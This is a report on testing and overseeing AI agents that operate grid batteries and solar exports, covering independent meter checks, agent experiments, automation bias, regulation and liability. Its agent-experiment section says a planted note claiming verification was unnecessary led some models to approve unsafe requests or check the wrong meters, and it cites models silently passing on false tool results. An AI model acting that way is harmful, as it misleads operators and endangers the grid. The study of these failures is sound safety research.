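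*AgentAssay* (2026) suggests three possible results for such retests instead of two. The software calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the owner requires a pass rate of 99%, an agent that passes 290 of 300 tests fails. If it passes all 300, the result is still inconclusive because the interval extends down to 98.7%. The agent would need to pass about 400 tests without a failure to meet the requirement. The previous version can keep running in the meantime.

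### Which stages have published evidence

Most published evidence comes from the first two stages. Researchers have tested home-energy agents by replaying past electricity prices, and have injected faults into simulated grids and a simulated home. Much of this work used small or older models, and very little involved a grid battery with market commitments.

Evidence from shadow running is limited. The nearest example is the Californian operator's advisory assistant for maintenance requests, and its published results cover speed but not errors. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, describes pilots with its member utilities as the next phase of its testing. According to EPRI's *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, the pilots will measure accuracy, trust and the effect on operations.

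There appear to be no published figures on how often agents breach operating limits in live service. Some home-battery companies already sell agents that carry out plans, so they may have the relevant records, but they mostly publish savings figures. A useful report would give the number of days in operation, the limits in force, every breach and near miss, and the dates when the model or its instructions changed.

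## Whether an automatic check still protects when its data are wrong

A physics check relies on measurements and records that can be wrong. If the false 60 MWh figure that led to the mistaken 50 MWh sale came from the battery management system, a check using the same figure would also approve the sale. The check's agreement with the agent would not be independent confirmation, because both would rely on the same faulty reading.

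An agent and the check meant to catch its mistakes can both fail from the same cause, which Xia calls a shared-evidence failure. Rafy had already found that a check with inaccurate line ratings could approve 30% of unsafe actions. In November 2026, Xia tested what happens when someone falsifies the data or the records contain mistakes, and whether separate measurements help.

### Requests to export more solar power

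The study simulates a feeder, the local network that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. The feeder has 123 nodes and 26 solar installations with a total capacity of 8.13 MW. At midday their exports raise the voltage, so the operator caps each installation's output. An agent, an aggregator or any other software may then send a request to raise the caps of two to five installations. The request is safe if granting it leaves no voltage on the feeder more than 5% above nominal.

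Distribution feeders have few sensors, so the operator's state estimate relies heavily on data that solar installations report through their manufacturers' cloud services, and on load forecasts that are typically off by 30%. The network's digital twin is built from records of how the lines run, where each customer connects and how each inverter is set. An agent and an ordinary physics check both use all these data.

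Xia generated 1,654 requests and hid the true state of the grid from the operator's software, so that a separate program could judge each decision. Every request would bring the highest voltage close to the limit, to between 4% and 6.5% above nominal. The test is deliberately hard, so its error rates don't apply to everyday requests, most of which would be easier to judge.

### A check with its own measurements

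The proposed remedy uses customers' electricity meters, which send their readings through a different channel from the solar installations. The software reads the voltage at the four metered points where it expects the request to raise the voltage most. At each one it tests whether

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ highest allowed voltage

The network twin still predicts the rise, but from the caps that the operator set rather than the output that the installations report. The starting voltage no longer depends on the state estimate.

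In an illustrative case, a customer has a nominal supply of 120 volts and an upper limit of 126. The state estimate puts the present voltage at 123.0 volts, and the twin predicts that the request will add 2.2 volts. The ordinary check adds these to get 125.2 volts and approves the request. The independent check adds the same 2.2 volts to the customer's meter reading of 124.8, gets 127.0 and rejects it.

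This calculation fails if the twin's predicted rise is wrong, so the software also takes a trial step. It carries out half of the request, reads the same meters again and compares the change with the prediction. Suppose the meter reads 122.5 volts and the twin predicts a rise of 2.2 volts, to 124.7. Half the request should then add 1.1 volts. If the reading rises by 2.0 volts instead, the full request would probably add about 4.0 and take the voltage to 126.5, so the software rejects it.

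A trial step is more precise than a single reading. If a meter always reads 0.3 volts too high, the error disappears when the software subtracts the reading before the step from the reading after it. The step itself must also be safe, so the software takes a half step only if the voltage would stay clearly below the limit even if it rose 1.5 times as much as predicted. Otherwise, it carries out only a quarter of the request.

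### What each check let through

The table gives the unsafe-approval rate when the solar installations' data were false and when the records listed one installation on the wrong phase (one of the feeder's three live conductors). The last column gives the false-rejection rate with correct data.

| Check | Unsafe approvals, false data | Unsafe approvals, wrong phase | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
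| Ordinary check | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary check with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary check with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Asking the same installations again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Meters compared with the state estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Meters plus predicted rise | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Meters plus predicted rise, then a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

With correct data, the ordinary check approved only 3% of unsafe requests. It also includes the usual tests for bad data, which look for readings that are inconsistent with the rest. Those tests can miss errors that are consistent with one another, and they missed most of the false data.

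Widening the margin to allow for uncertainty worked poorly. The 1% margin rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones. Asking the same installations for new readings barely helped, because the new readings came through the same channel that was already supplying false data.

The meters helped much less when the software only checked whether they roughly agreed with the state estimate. A meter can be off by 0.3% or so, so the check has to allow small differences, and a slightly false estimate can pass. Near the limit, an error that small can determine whether a request is safe. Recalculating the result from the meter reading avoids this problem because the calculation doesn't use the false estimate.

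In Xia's test, adding the four meter readings to the state estimate protected less well than the direct comparison, though engineers might prefer it because the estimate is designed to combine measurements. With both methods tuned to reject about the same share of safe requests, the unsafe approval rate under false data was 32% with the improved estimate and 8% with the direct comparison. The 8% is higher than in the table because the tuning made the check more lenient. The estimate also included many false readings, so the four correct ones removed only about a sixth of the error. Giving the solar installations' data much less weight lowered the rate to 10%, but an operator has to know in advance which data to distrust.

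The independent check wrongly rejected 22% of safe requests, nearly all of them very close to the limit. Without the trial step, it rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. For example, a meter that reads 0.3 volts too high is enough to make the check block a release that would leave the true voltage at 125.8 volts. According to Xia, the check almost never rejects requests further from the limit, so an operator could reserve it for close cases.

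More accurate meters reduce both unsafe approvals and false rejections. When Xia cut the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, unsafe approvals under false data fell from 4.0% to 1.4% and false rejections from 36% to 9%. Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections, since each additional meter is another chance for a small error to block a request. With one meter, the full check approved 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% of unsafe requests and rejected 37% of safe ones.

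Attacks adapted to the independent check raised its unsafe approvals from 3.1% to 20%, so the lower figure understates the rate to expect from a determined opponent. The 20% is still far below the ordinary check's 95% under a simpler attack.

The study has one author and uses one simulated feeder. It considers only voltage under steady conditions, and leaves out overloaded lines, frequency and stored energy. Its simulated meters return readings without delay, whereas real ones take minutes to respond. A delay of minutes may be acceptable for a change that lasts all afternoon, but in Australia a battery gets a new target every five minutes.

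Wrong data also do less harm when a grid is well within its limits. Bahi and Masrur inserted 257 faults into the messages of the forecasting and voltage-estimating agents in their simulated rural network, and only three led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from the dispatching agent's own errors, which an ordinary check can catch.

Falsified data may be rare too. If they affected one unsafe request in a hundred, and the rest had correct data, the ordinary check would approve about

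0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 95% = 3.9%

of unsafe requests, hardly more than the 3% it approves anyway. An average like this is misleading if an intruder can choose the moment and affect many installations together. Xia cites a 2025 security study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large manufacturers. For ordinary mistakes in records, which nobody times to cause harm, the average is more informative.

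### How often records are wrong

Phase labels are a common source of wrong data. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% are incorrect or unknown in some distribution grids. The share varies greatly between feeders. In *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method* (2022), researchers compared a utility's records with phases inferred from meter data. On a feeder with 450 labels, they flagged 38 as wrong, and verification confirmed 37 of them. On another, with 73 labels, they found no errors.

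If a tenth of unsafe requests involved a wrongly labelled installation, the ordinary check would approve about 7% of all unsafe requests, more than twice as many as with perfect records. The independent check is also weakest for these installations. The twin predicts a voltage rise on the wrong phase, and although the meter readings are independent, the software uses the same records to determine which phase each meter is on.

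The trial step partly makes up for this because it shows how the real grid responds. The meter comparison alone approved 28% of unsafe requests with a wrong phase label, and the trial step alone approved 21%. Together they approved 12%. They also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia counts those rejections as correct because the model was wrong and a person should look at it. In most of the remaining unsafe approvals, the software had taken only a quarter step, which changed the voltage so little that random variation in the readings could hide the difference.

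Other errors in the records led to fewer unsafe approvals. When a line's impedance (its opposition to current) was 60% higher than recorded, the ordinary check approved 24% of unsafe requests and the independent check approved 10%. When an inverter's automatic voltage control was listed as on in the register but was actually off, the ordinary check approved 12% and the independent check 3%.

Wrong inverter settings are widespread in practice. In AEMC's *Review into CER technical standards* (2023), the commission reports an estimate by AEMO that about 65% of new installations in eastern and southern Australia did not comply with the technical standard in early 2022. Compliance has improved a great deal since, but estimates of how much depend on who measures it. AEMO's *Compliance of Distributed Energy Resources with Technical Settings* (2025) gives several figures for inverters installed in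 early 2024:

| Source of the estimate | Correctly set |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' data from internet-connected inverters | 94% |
| Smart-meter checks, United Energy | 92% |
| Smart-meter checks, Victorian Power Networks | 89% |
| Smart-meter checks, SA Power Networks | 82% |
| Smart-meter checks, Ausgrid | 72–84%, depending on the method |

A check that relied on the manufacturers' figures would put the share of wrongly set inverters at 6%, whereas meter data from SA Power Networks' area point to 18%. The manufacturers' data may still be accurate, because they cover only about 65% of new installations, and inverters with no internet connection may be worse. AEMO adds that someone may have changed the voltage settings after choosing the right standard. In laboratory tests of 21 inverters that were all set to the right standard, several disconnected during a disturbance when the standard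 required them to stay connected. Finding that fault requires a test of how the device responds, because even an accurate register of settings would not show it.

Large data errors are easier to detect, but they can stop the check from approving safe requests. When Xia's records showed a switch in the wrong position, the tests for bad data rejected every request, safe or unsafe, and would have kept doing so until someone corrected the records.

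Something similar happened before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. *August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes how MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the Midwest, lost its automatic analysis for most of the afternoon. At 14:02 a line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected, but MISO's model still showed it in service. The measured flows no longer fitted the model, so the state estimator could not find a solution. An operator mistakenly confirmed that the line was working, and an engineer therefore kept trying to solve the model with the wrong status. The problem ended when MISO learned the line's true status in a phone call with PJM, the neighbouring operator. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, two minutes before the uncontrollable part of the blackout began.

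The phone call worked because PJM's information did not come from MISO's model. But a second source is useful only if people or software will act on it when it contradicts the first. Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, where the alarm system had failed, relied on outdated information to dismiss correct reports from outside.

### Whether agents look for a second source

Xia also tested whether agents would detect false data without a check. Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 each handled the same requests with seven tools, including the state estimate, the network twin, up to 12 meter readings and one trial step. The tools labelled each result with its source. An agent could approve a request in full or in part, reject it or pass it to a person.

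The agents checked the meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, the agents reduced the request, rejected it or passed it on. The table shows the number of unsafe requests that ended with a voltage above the limit. The last column shows how much of the requested power the agents released when the data were correct and the whole request was safe.

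| Decision-maker | False data | False data and a misleading note | Wrong phase label | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 68% |
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 100% |

A second set of false data, designed to differ as little as possible from the truth, also caused no violations. In total, none of the 174 unsafe requests led to a violation, and Xia calculates an upper bound of 2.1% on the true violation rate. That bound is too optimistic for new situations, because the same 29 cases were reused across all three models and both attacks.

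The misleading note attached to the request said that no verification was needed. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar installations and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. An agent can appear thorough while checking the wrong meters, which is a good reason for software to choose them.

Giving the agents written rules for verification did not clearly help. With a wrong phase label, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These changes could be due to chance. All the approvals satisfied the written rules, which were simpler than the statistical tests in the check. With the rules, Opus also took the voltage 0.04% above the limit in one case of false data.

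The agents were cautious and released about a quarter to a third less power than they safely could have, while the independent check allowed 96% of the safe amount when it screened the script's requests. The agents' own trial steps broke the limit in 7 of the 1,027 runs that included such a step, but never by more than 0.07%.

Agents showed poorer judgement in other research. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results that tools returned to 14 models. When a calculation tool's answer was off by 1% to 100%, the models passed it on 35.5% of the time on average. They did so almost as often on problems they could solve correctly without the tool. Even when the answer was off by a factor of 2 to 101, they passed it on 24.5% of the time.

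When two Qwen models passed on a wrong result, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and had usually included the correct value as well. Across the calculation and web-search tests, only 4.2% of the answers that contained false information included a warning to the user.

Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls modestly reduced their use of wrong calculations, from 40% to 30%. The six models accepted far fewer of the same wrong results, only 1.8%, when a user supplied them instead of a tool.

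Unlike those models, Xia's agents had a second source for the same quantity, labels showing where each figure came from, and a task that was plainly about staying within a limit. They were also more capable than most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. The stronger models in that study, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, took only the web-search test, where they adopted false information about half the time. It seems likely that good agents will use an independent source if they have one but can't be relied on to notice an error without it.

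### Whether to make the check compulsory

Xia applied the independent check to the agents' decisions afterwards. The check removed seven of the eight violations in the table, added none, and reduced the safe power released by at most four percentage points. This result favours a compulsory check, but it compares agents that had a check imposed on them with agents that had to devise their own.

In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the check as a tool. In one version, the grid carried out whatever the agent submitted, and in the other it carried out only releases that the check had approved. Some requests contained false data with the misleading note, some had wrong phase labels, and some had correct data.

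| Decision-maker | Used the check when voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never calls the check | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Haiku called the check in 91% of runs even when the note said that verification was unnecessary. Making the check compulsory raised Haiku's use to almost 100% but did not reduce violations. They rose slightly, which could be due to chance. Every violation by an agent followed an approval from the check, except for one trial step that itself went 0.01% over the limit. Nearly all the violations involved wrong phase labels. After a quarter step, 44 of the 135 releases that the check approved for the agents were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after a half step.

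If an owner's agent already uses the check, improving the check is therefore worth more than enforcing it. One option would be to refuse to approve anything based on a quarter step alone. Xia suggests taking a larger step where the readings allow it, or reading the meters a second time.

The case for enforcement is that an owner can't be sure the agent will keep using the check voluntarily. The trial covered only two models from one company, with 50 cases for each condition, and a new model or different instructions could change how often the agent uses the check. The script, which was the worst case, caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though it then released no power because it never asked for approval. Making the check compulsory reduced safe power by five percentage points for Haiku and two for Sonnet, but neither difference was statistically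 clear. On these figures, enforcement protects against a worse agent with little loss of safe power, but it doesn't prevent errors that the check can't detect.

### What independent evidence would mean for a battery

Xia's study did not include batteries, so applying its approach to them is an inference. The state of charge most needs a second source, because the battery management system calculates it and both the agent and the check usually use that figure without verifying it.

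Reading the cell voltages again would not settle whether the example battery holds 40 or 60 MWh. According to *LiFePO4 Battery SOC Estimation under OCV-SOC Curve Error* (2024), in the flat middle of the voltage range, a one-millivolt error in the assumed voltage curve can shift the estimated state of charge by nearly 5%. An error of about four millivolts could therefore account for the 20 MWh difference.

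A separate energy meter at the grid connection would be better. Suppose the battery was full, at 100 MWh, and has since delivered 73 MWh and drawn 22 MWh, with 9% lost in each direction. The energy left is

100 − 73 / 0.91 + 22 × 0.91 ≈ 40 MWh

The battery management system reports 60 MWh, so one of the two figures is badly wrong, and the owner knows this before selling anything.

The count becomes less reliable over time. If the true loss is 7% each way, the battery holds 42 MWh, a difference that hardly matters. But every 100 MWh delivered and recharged adds almost 5 MWh to the error. After the equivalent of four full cycles without reaching full charge, the count could be off by 20 MWh, as far off as the estimate it was meant to test. A battery that sells reserve may go that long between full charges because it has to stay near the middle of its range. Brändle and Hug note that more advanced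 estimation methods also depend partly on adding up current and can't reliably prevent this drift.

The owner could use a trial step too, but a short test discharge mainly tests power. Five minutes at 50 MW takes about 4 MWh, which the battery can supply whether it holds 40 or 60 MWh. To test how much energy is stored, the owner would have to discharge the battery to about 15% charge, where the voltage starts to fall steeply. At full power, that takes 54 minutes if the battery holds 60 MWh and 30 minutes if it holds 40 MWh.

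| Evidence | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Energy meter, counted from the last full charge | An estimate that has drifted, a forecast mistaken for a reading | A loss of capacity |
| Five-minute discharge in the middle of the range | A lost connection, a faulty inverter, an ignored setpoint | 20 MWh of missing energy |
| Discharge to about 15% | The energy that is really there | Nothing about the charge, but it uses up energy the owner may have sold |
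| Simulated drop in frequency, sent to the controller | A wrong droop setting, as at Hornsdale | Missing energy |

Like the customer meters with wrong phase labels, an energy meter relies on a record that can be wrong. Its count starts from a recorded capacity of 100 MWh. If the cells have aged and hold only 90 MWh when full, the battery holds 30 MWh when the meter shows 40. The weakest cells can reduce the usable energy further, because the battery has to stop when they are empty. Cornejo, Meyer-Schwickerath and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell*, studied a real system of 324 reused cells. A model fitted without the individual cell voltages followed the average cell and overestimated the state of charge by up to 23%. A new battery's cells should be better matched, but its owner would still need to discharge it fully from time to time to measure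 its capacity.

Averaging two figures that disagree would repeat the mistake of mixing good readings into a false estimate. The average of 40 and 60 MWh is 50 MWh, just enough for the check to approve a 50 MWh sale. A safer rule is to plan with the lower figure, less a small margin, until someone finds the cause of the disagreement. With a 2 MWh margin, the owner would sell 38 MWh at $80 per MWh. If the battery really holds 60 MWh, the owner gives up $960 compared with selling 50 MWh, or less if the leftover energy sells later. If it holds 40 MWh and supply is tight that evening, selling 38 MWh avoids a loss of about $9,000. On such an evening, selling less is better if the lower figure has more than about a 10% chance of being right.

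## Whether people catch errors in time, and who answers for them

Suppose a company runs 50 grid batteries in Australia, and each needs a decision every five minutes. That is 14,400 decisions a day, or an average of ten a minute, day and night. If a single person on duty had to approve every one, they would have six seconds for each on average, which is enough to read a number and click but not to check whether the number is right.

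| Time per approval | Hours of work a day | People reviewing at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 24 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | 5 |
| 3.5 minutes, as for CAISO's maintenance requests | 840 | 35 |

At $90 an hour, the last row costs $75,600 a day, or about $1,500 for each battery. These figures are too low because they are calculated as if the work were spread evenly, when in practice all 50 decisions fall due together at the start of each interval. An approver who takes six seconds over each decision reaches the last one just as the interval ends.

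### Which decisions leave time to think

Human approval can prevent a loss only if the person notices the agent's error, decides what to do and acts before the agent's decision takes effect. The time available to do this varies widely.

| Decision | Time before it takes effect | What a person can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response | Milliseconds to seconds | Approve the controller's settings beforehand |
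| Five-minute bid change or setpoint | Seconds to minutes | Set limits, handle exceptions, stop the agent |
| Day-ahead bid | Hours | Review each bid |
| Planned maintenance, new firmware or settings | Days or weeks | Review the plan, consult a colleague, test the result |

Day-ahead bids suit human review best. Fifty bids at three and a half minutes each take just under three hours, so one trader can check them all in a morning. Changes to firmware and settings are less frequent and should get the longest review, because they affect every later response. Even with enough time, people may not check. Hornsdale's owner did not test its battery after the firmware update, although it had months to do so.

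For the five-minute decisions, the realistic choice is approval by exception, where software releases routine actions and sends only doubtful ones to a person. If the software releases 99% of the 14,400 daily decisions, 144 remain for a person to review, which takes about eight hours. If it releases 95%, 720 remain, and reviewing them takes 42 hours.

Exceptions also tend to occur together. A price spike could trigger one for every battery in the same interval, and one trader would need nearly three hours to work through them. The company therefore has to decide in advance what each battery does while its request is pending.

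### How often people accept wrong advice

An approver with plenty of time may still agree with a wrong recommendation. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of following a machine's advice without checking it, and they have measured it mostly in aviation and medicine.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the aid usually was. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it 65% of the time.

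Professionals do better, but not by as much as one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong, from what the radiologists believed was an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
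| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience more than doubled the success rate when the advice was bad but made little difference when the advice was good. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the bad-advice cases wrong.

Advice from language models has a similar effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

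None of these people was a grid operator, and the control-room projects described earlier didn't measure how many wrong recommendations staff accepted, so the size of the effect in a control room is unknown. Grid operators train on simulators and know their own network, which should help. But they have less time than a doctor with a written case, and they have little reason to keep checking an agent that is right 999 times in a thousand.

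An agent that erred once in a thousand decisions would make roughly 14 wrong proposals a day across 50 batteries. If traders accepted wrong advice as often as Skitka's students did, about nine of those would go through. The students' rate may be far too high for traders, but anyone who counts human approval as a safeguard needs to know how often traders accept wrong advice, and at present would have to guess.

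### Four ways to make approval work better

**Planted errors.** Airport security software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert, because people miss things more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching pictures of cluttered bags for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only one in a hundred did. In a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through a later period with few targets.

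The experiment closest to a control room is *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely.

Planting errors also lets the company measure how often the approver catches them. If the software adds five false requests a day to the 144 exceptions, the trader will have seen 100 false ones after 20 days. If the trader has caught 70 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 61% and 79%, and the company can use this estimate to decide how much authority to give the agent. The software must make sure that an approved fake never reaches a battery.

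**A second person.** Two traders who look at the same screen and trust the same agent tend to miss the same errors. If each missed 30% of errors independently, both would miss only 9%. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka et al., 2000) found that two people were as likely as one to miss what the aid missed and to follow it when it was wrong. A second approver probably has to use different information, such as the grid meter instead of the agent's summary, to be worth the salary.

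One safeguard is to have the approver write down the answer they expect before seeing the agent's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, one of which was to make them wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked them least, so busy traders would be tempted to type anything just to see the agent's answer.

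If the trader had been required to enter the battery's charge before the mistaken 50 MWh sale, they would have had to look at the screen. This check can reveal that an agent misread the charge, but not that the battery's own estimate is wrong. An extra minute per decision would take 50 minutes a day for 50 day-ahead bids, but 240 hours for 14,400 decisions.

**Approval by exception** has the weakest direct evidence of these remedies, although the arithmetic makes some form of it unavoidable. It focuses people's attention on the cases that software flags as doubtful, but they never see the errors that the software misses.

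Explanations are less certain to help. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents explainable AI as a way to overcome specialists' reluctance to trust recommendations they don't understand, but too much trust can be the greater danger for an approver. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources, which supports showing the origin and age of each figure on an approval screen.

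### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Article 14 requires the system's supplier to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

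An agent that acts alone within limits could comply without a person approving every action, provided that someone competent is watching and can intervene.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. One reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had finished one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

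Most battery agents may never fall under the duties at all. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which are not binding, read "safety component" narrowly. In the summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system is high-risk under this heading only if it meets three conditions:

- its purpose is to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly
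- it is used in managing or operating one of the listed services, such as electricity supply
- the company using it is one that its government has designated as a critical entity

Tools that only improve cost or efficiency are excluded, as is any tool used by a company without the designation. The Commission's examples for electricity show which tools it would include and which it would exclude.

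| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in order to monitor critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Guards the perimeter of a site | Yes |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage, as one precaution among several | No |
| Forecasts demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, under human supervision | No |

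The last example is the closest to a battery agent. The European Commission concedes that a faulty forecast could mislead market participants, cause "suboptimal dispatch" and affect the stability of the grid. It still puts the system outside the high-risk class because the link to any harm is indirect. Human supervision doesn't affect this classification because, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes, only a system's intended purpose counts.

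By this reasoning, an agent that trades the example battery's energy is an optimisation tool, whatever its mistakes might do to the grid. An AI system that blocks dangerous setpoints protects equipment directly and could well be high-risk. The guard would then face stricter rules than the agent it guards. (A physics check that only runs a conventional solver may not count as AI under the Act in the first place.)

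According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. An owner who installs an agent in 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant change, but engineers would treat it as one because the old test results would no longer apply.

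### What North American rules require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. It has long required the organisations that operate transmission and balance supply with demand to staff their control desks with certified operators. That requirement still applies when they add an agent, but it doesn't cover a battery's trading desk, where people can approve bids without this certification.

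NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations discussed the technology mainly as support for operators. The paper is not a standard, and it predates most of the agents described here. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, similarly considers language models promising as support tools under expert oversight, but writes that their probabilistic nature and limited context restrict their reliability in critical applications.

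NIST, the US standards institute, has a general framework for managing AI risks and began work on a version for critical infrastructure in 2026. The framework is voluntary, as is the advice on operational technology that nine security agencies issued in December 2025. The binding rules for a battery owner in North America are therefore mostly the ordinary ones that require it to deliver what it has sold.

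### Who pays when the battery fails to deliver

Under those ordinary rules, the company that made the commitment pays for a mistake, whether a trader, a bidding program, an agent or another company made it. EU law makes market participants responsible for the imbalances they cause, though they can pass that responsibility to another company by contract. In Australia, Hornsdale's owner repaid the fees and paid the penalty, although Tesla had installed the faulty update.

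Whether the owner can recover the money from someone else depends mainly on contracts. Suppose the owner's contract with the agent's supplier limits damages to one month's fee of $3,000. The mistaken sale of 50 MWh cost $9,200, so even if the supplier accepts all the blame, the owner still loses $6,200. If the wrong figure came from the battery management system, the agent's supplier will blame the battery's manufacturer and refuse to pay.

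Blaming the agent doesn't work. In a 2024 case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was small, and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a market operator seems unlikely to accept the same argument about a bid.

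Product liability law covers only some of the harm these errors can cause. The EU's new directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim for injury and for damage to private property, so a family could claim if faulty control software caused their home battery to catch fire. It doesn't cover property used only for business or purely financial losses, such as those of a company that lost $9,200 in an evening's trading.

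With home batteries, the aggregator owes the imbalance charge because it sold the power. How much it can recover from a household depends on their agreement. An aggregator that wants residents to stay in the programme would be unwise to charge them for its own agent's errors.

Inside the company, responsibility may fall on whoever clicked "approve". Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person can absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. A trader with six seconds for each decision is in that position. The company can report that a person approved every action, even though the trader had no fair chance of finding the error.

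Some utilities promise that people will remain accountable. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, wants to "automate the routine" without automating accountability or risk management, according to Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. It also plans to have agents carry out multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which ones. Such a promise means little unless the people accountable have time to review those processes and a record of what the agents did.

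### What the records can show

An expert whom Wilden interviewed in October 2026 said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. This is one person's remark, not a survey finding. Wilden's article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use of AI by utilities.

An opinion article in Utility Dive gives the example of a network-security monitoring system that flags 10,000 events a day, which an AI tool reduces to 500 for staff to review. An auditor checking compliance with a NERC standard may ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and most utilities couldn't answer, according to the article. Approval by exception creates the same problem for batteries. If software releases 14,256 of 14,400 decisions without human review, the record has to include the reasons for those as well as for the 144 that a person reviewed.

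It may not be clear which program acted. If an agent logs in with a trader's account, the market will record the bid as the trader's. In a survey reported by Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*, three-quarters of organisations said they don't fully oversee the accounts that agents and other AI tools use. The survey covered organisations in general, so utilities may do better or worse.

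New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry on 17 September 2026 into how electricity, gas and water utilities use AI, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). The commission wrote that the extent of that use "remains unclear". It ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and their policies and procedures, which it will compare with accepted governance frameworks.

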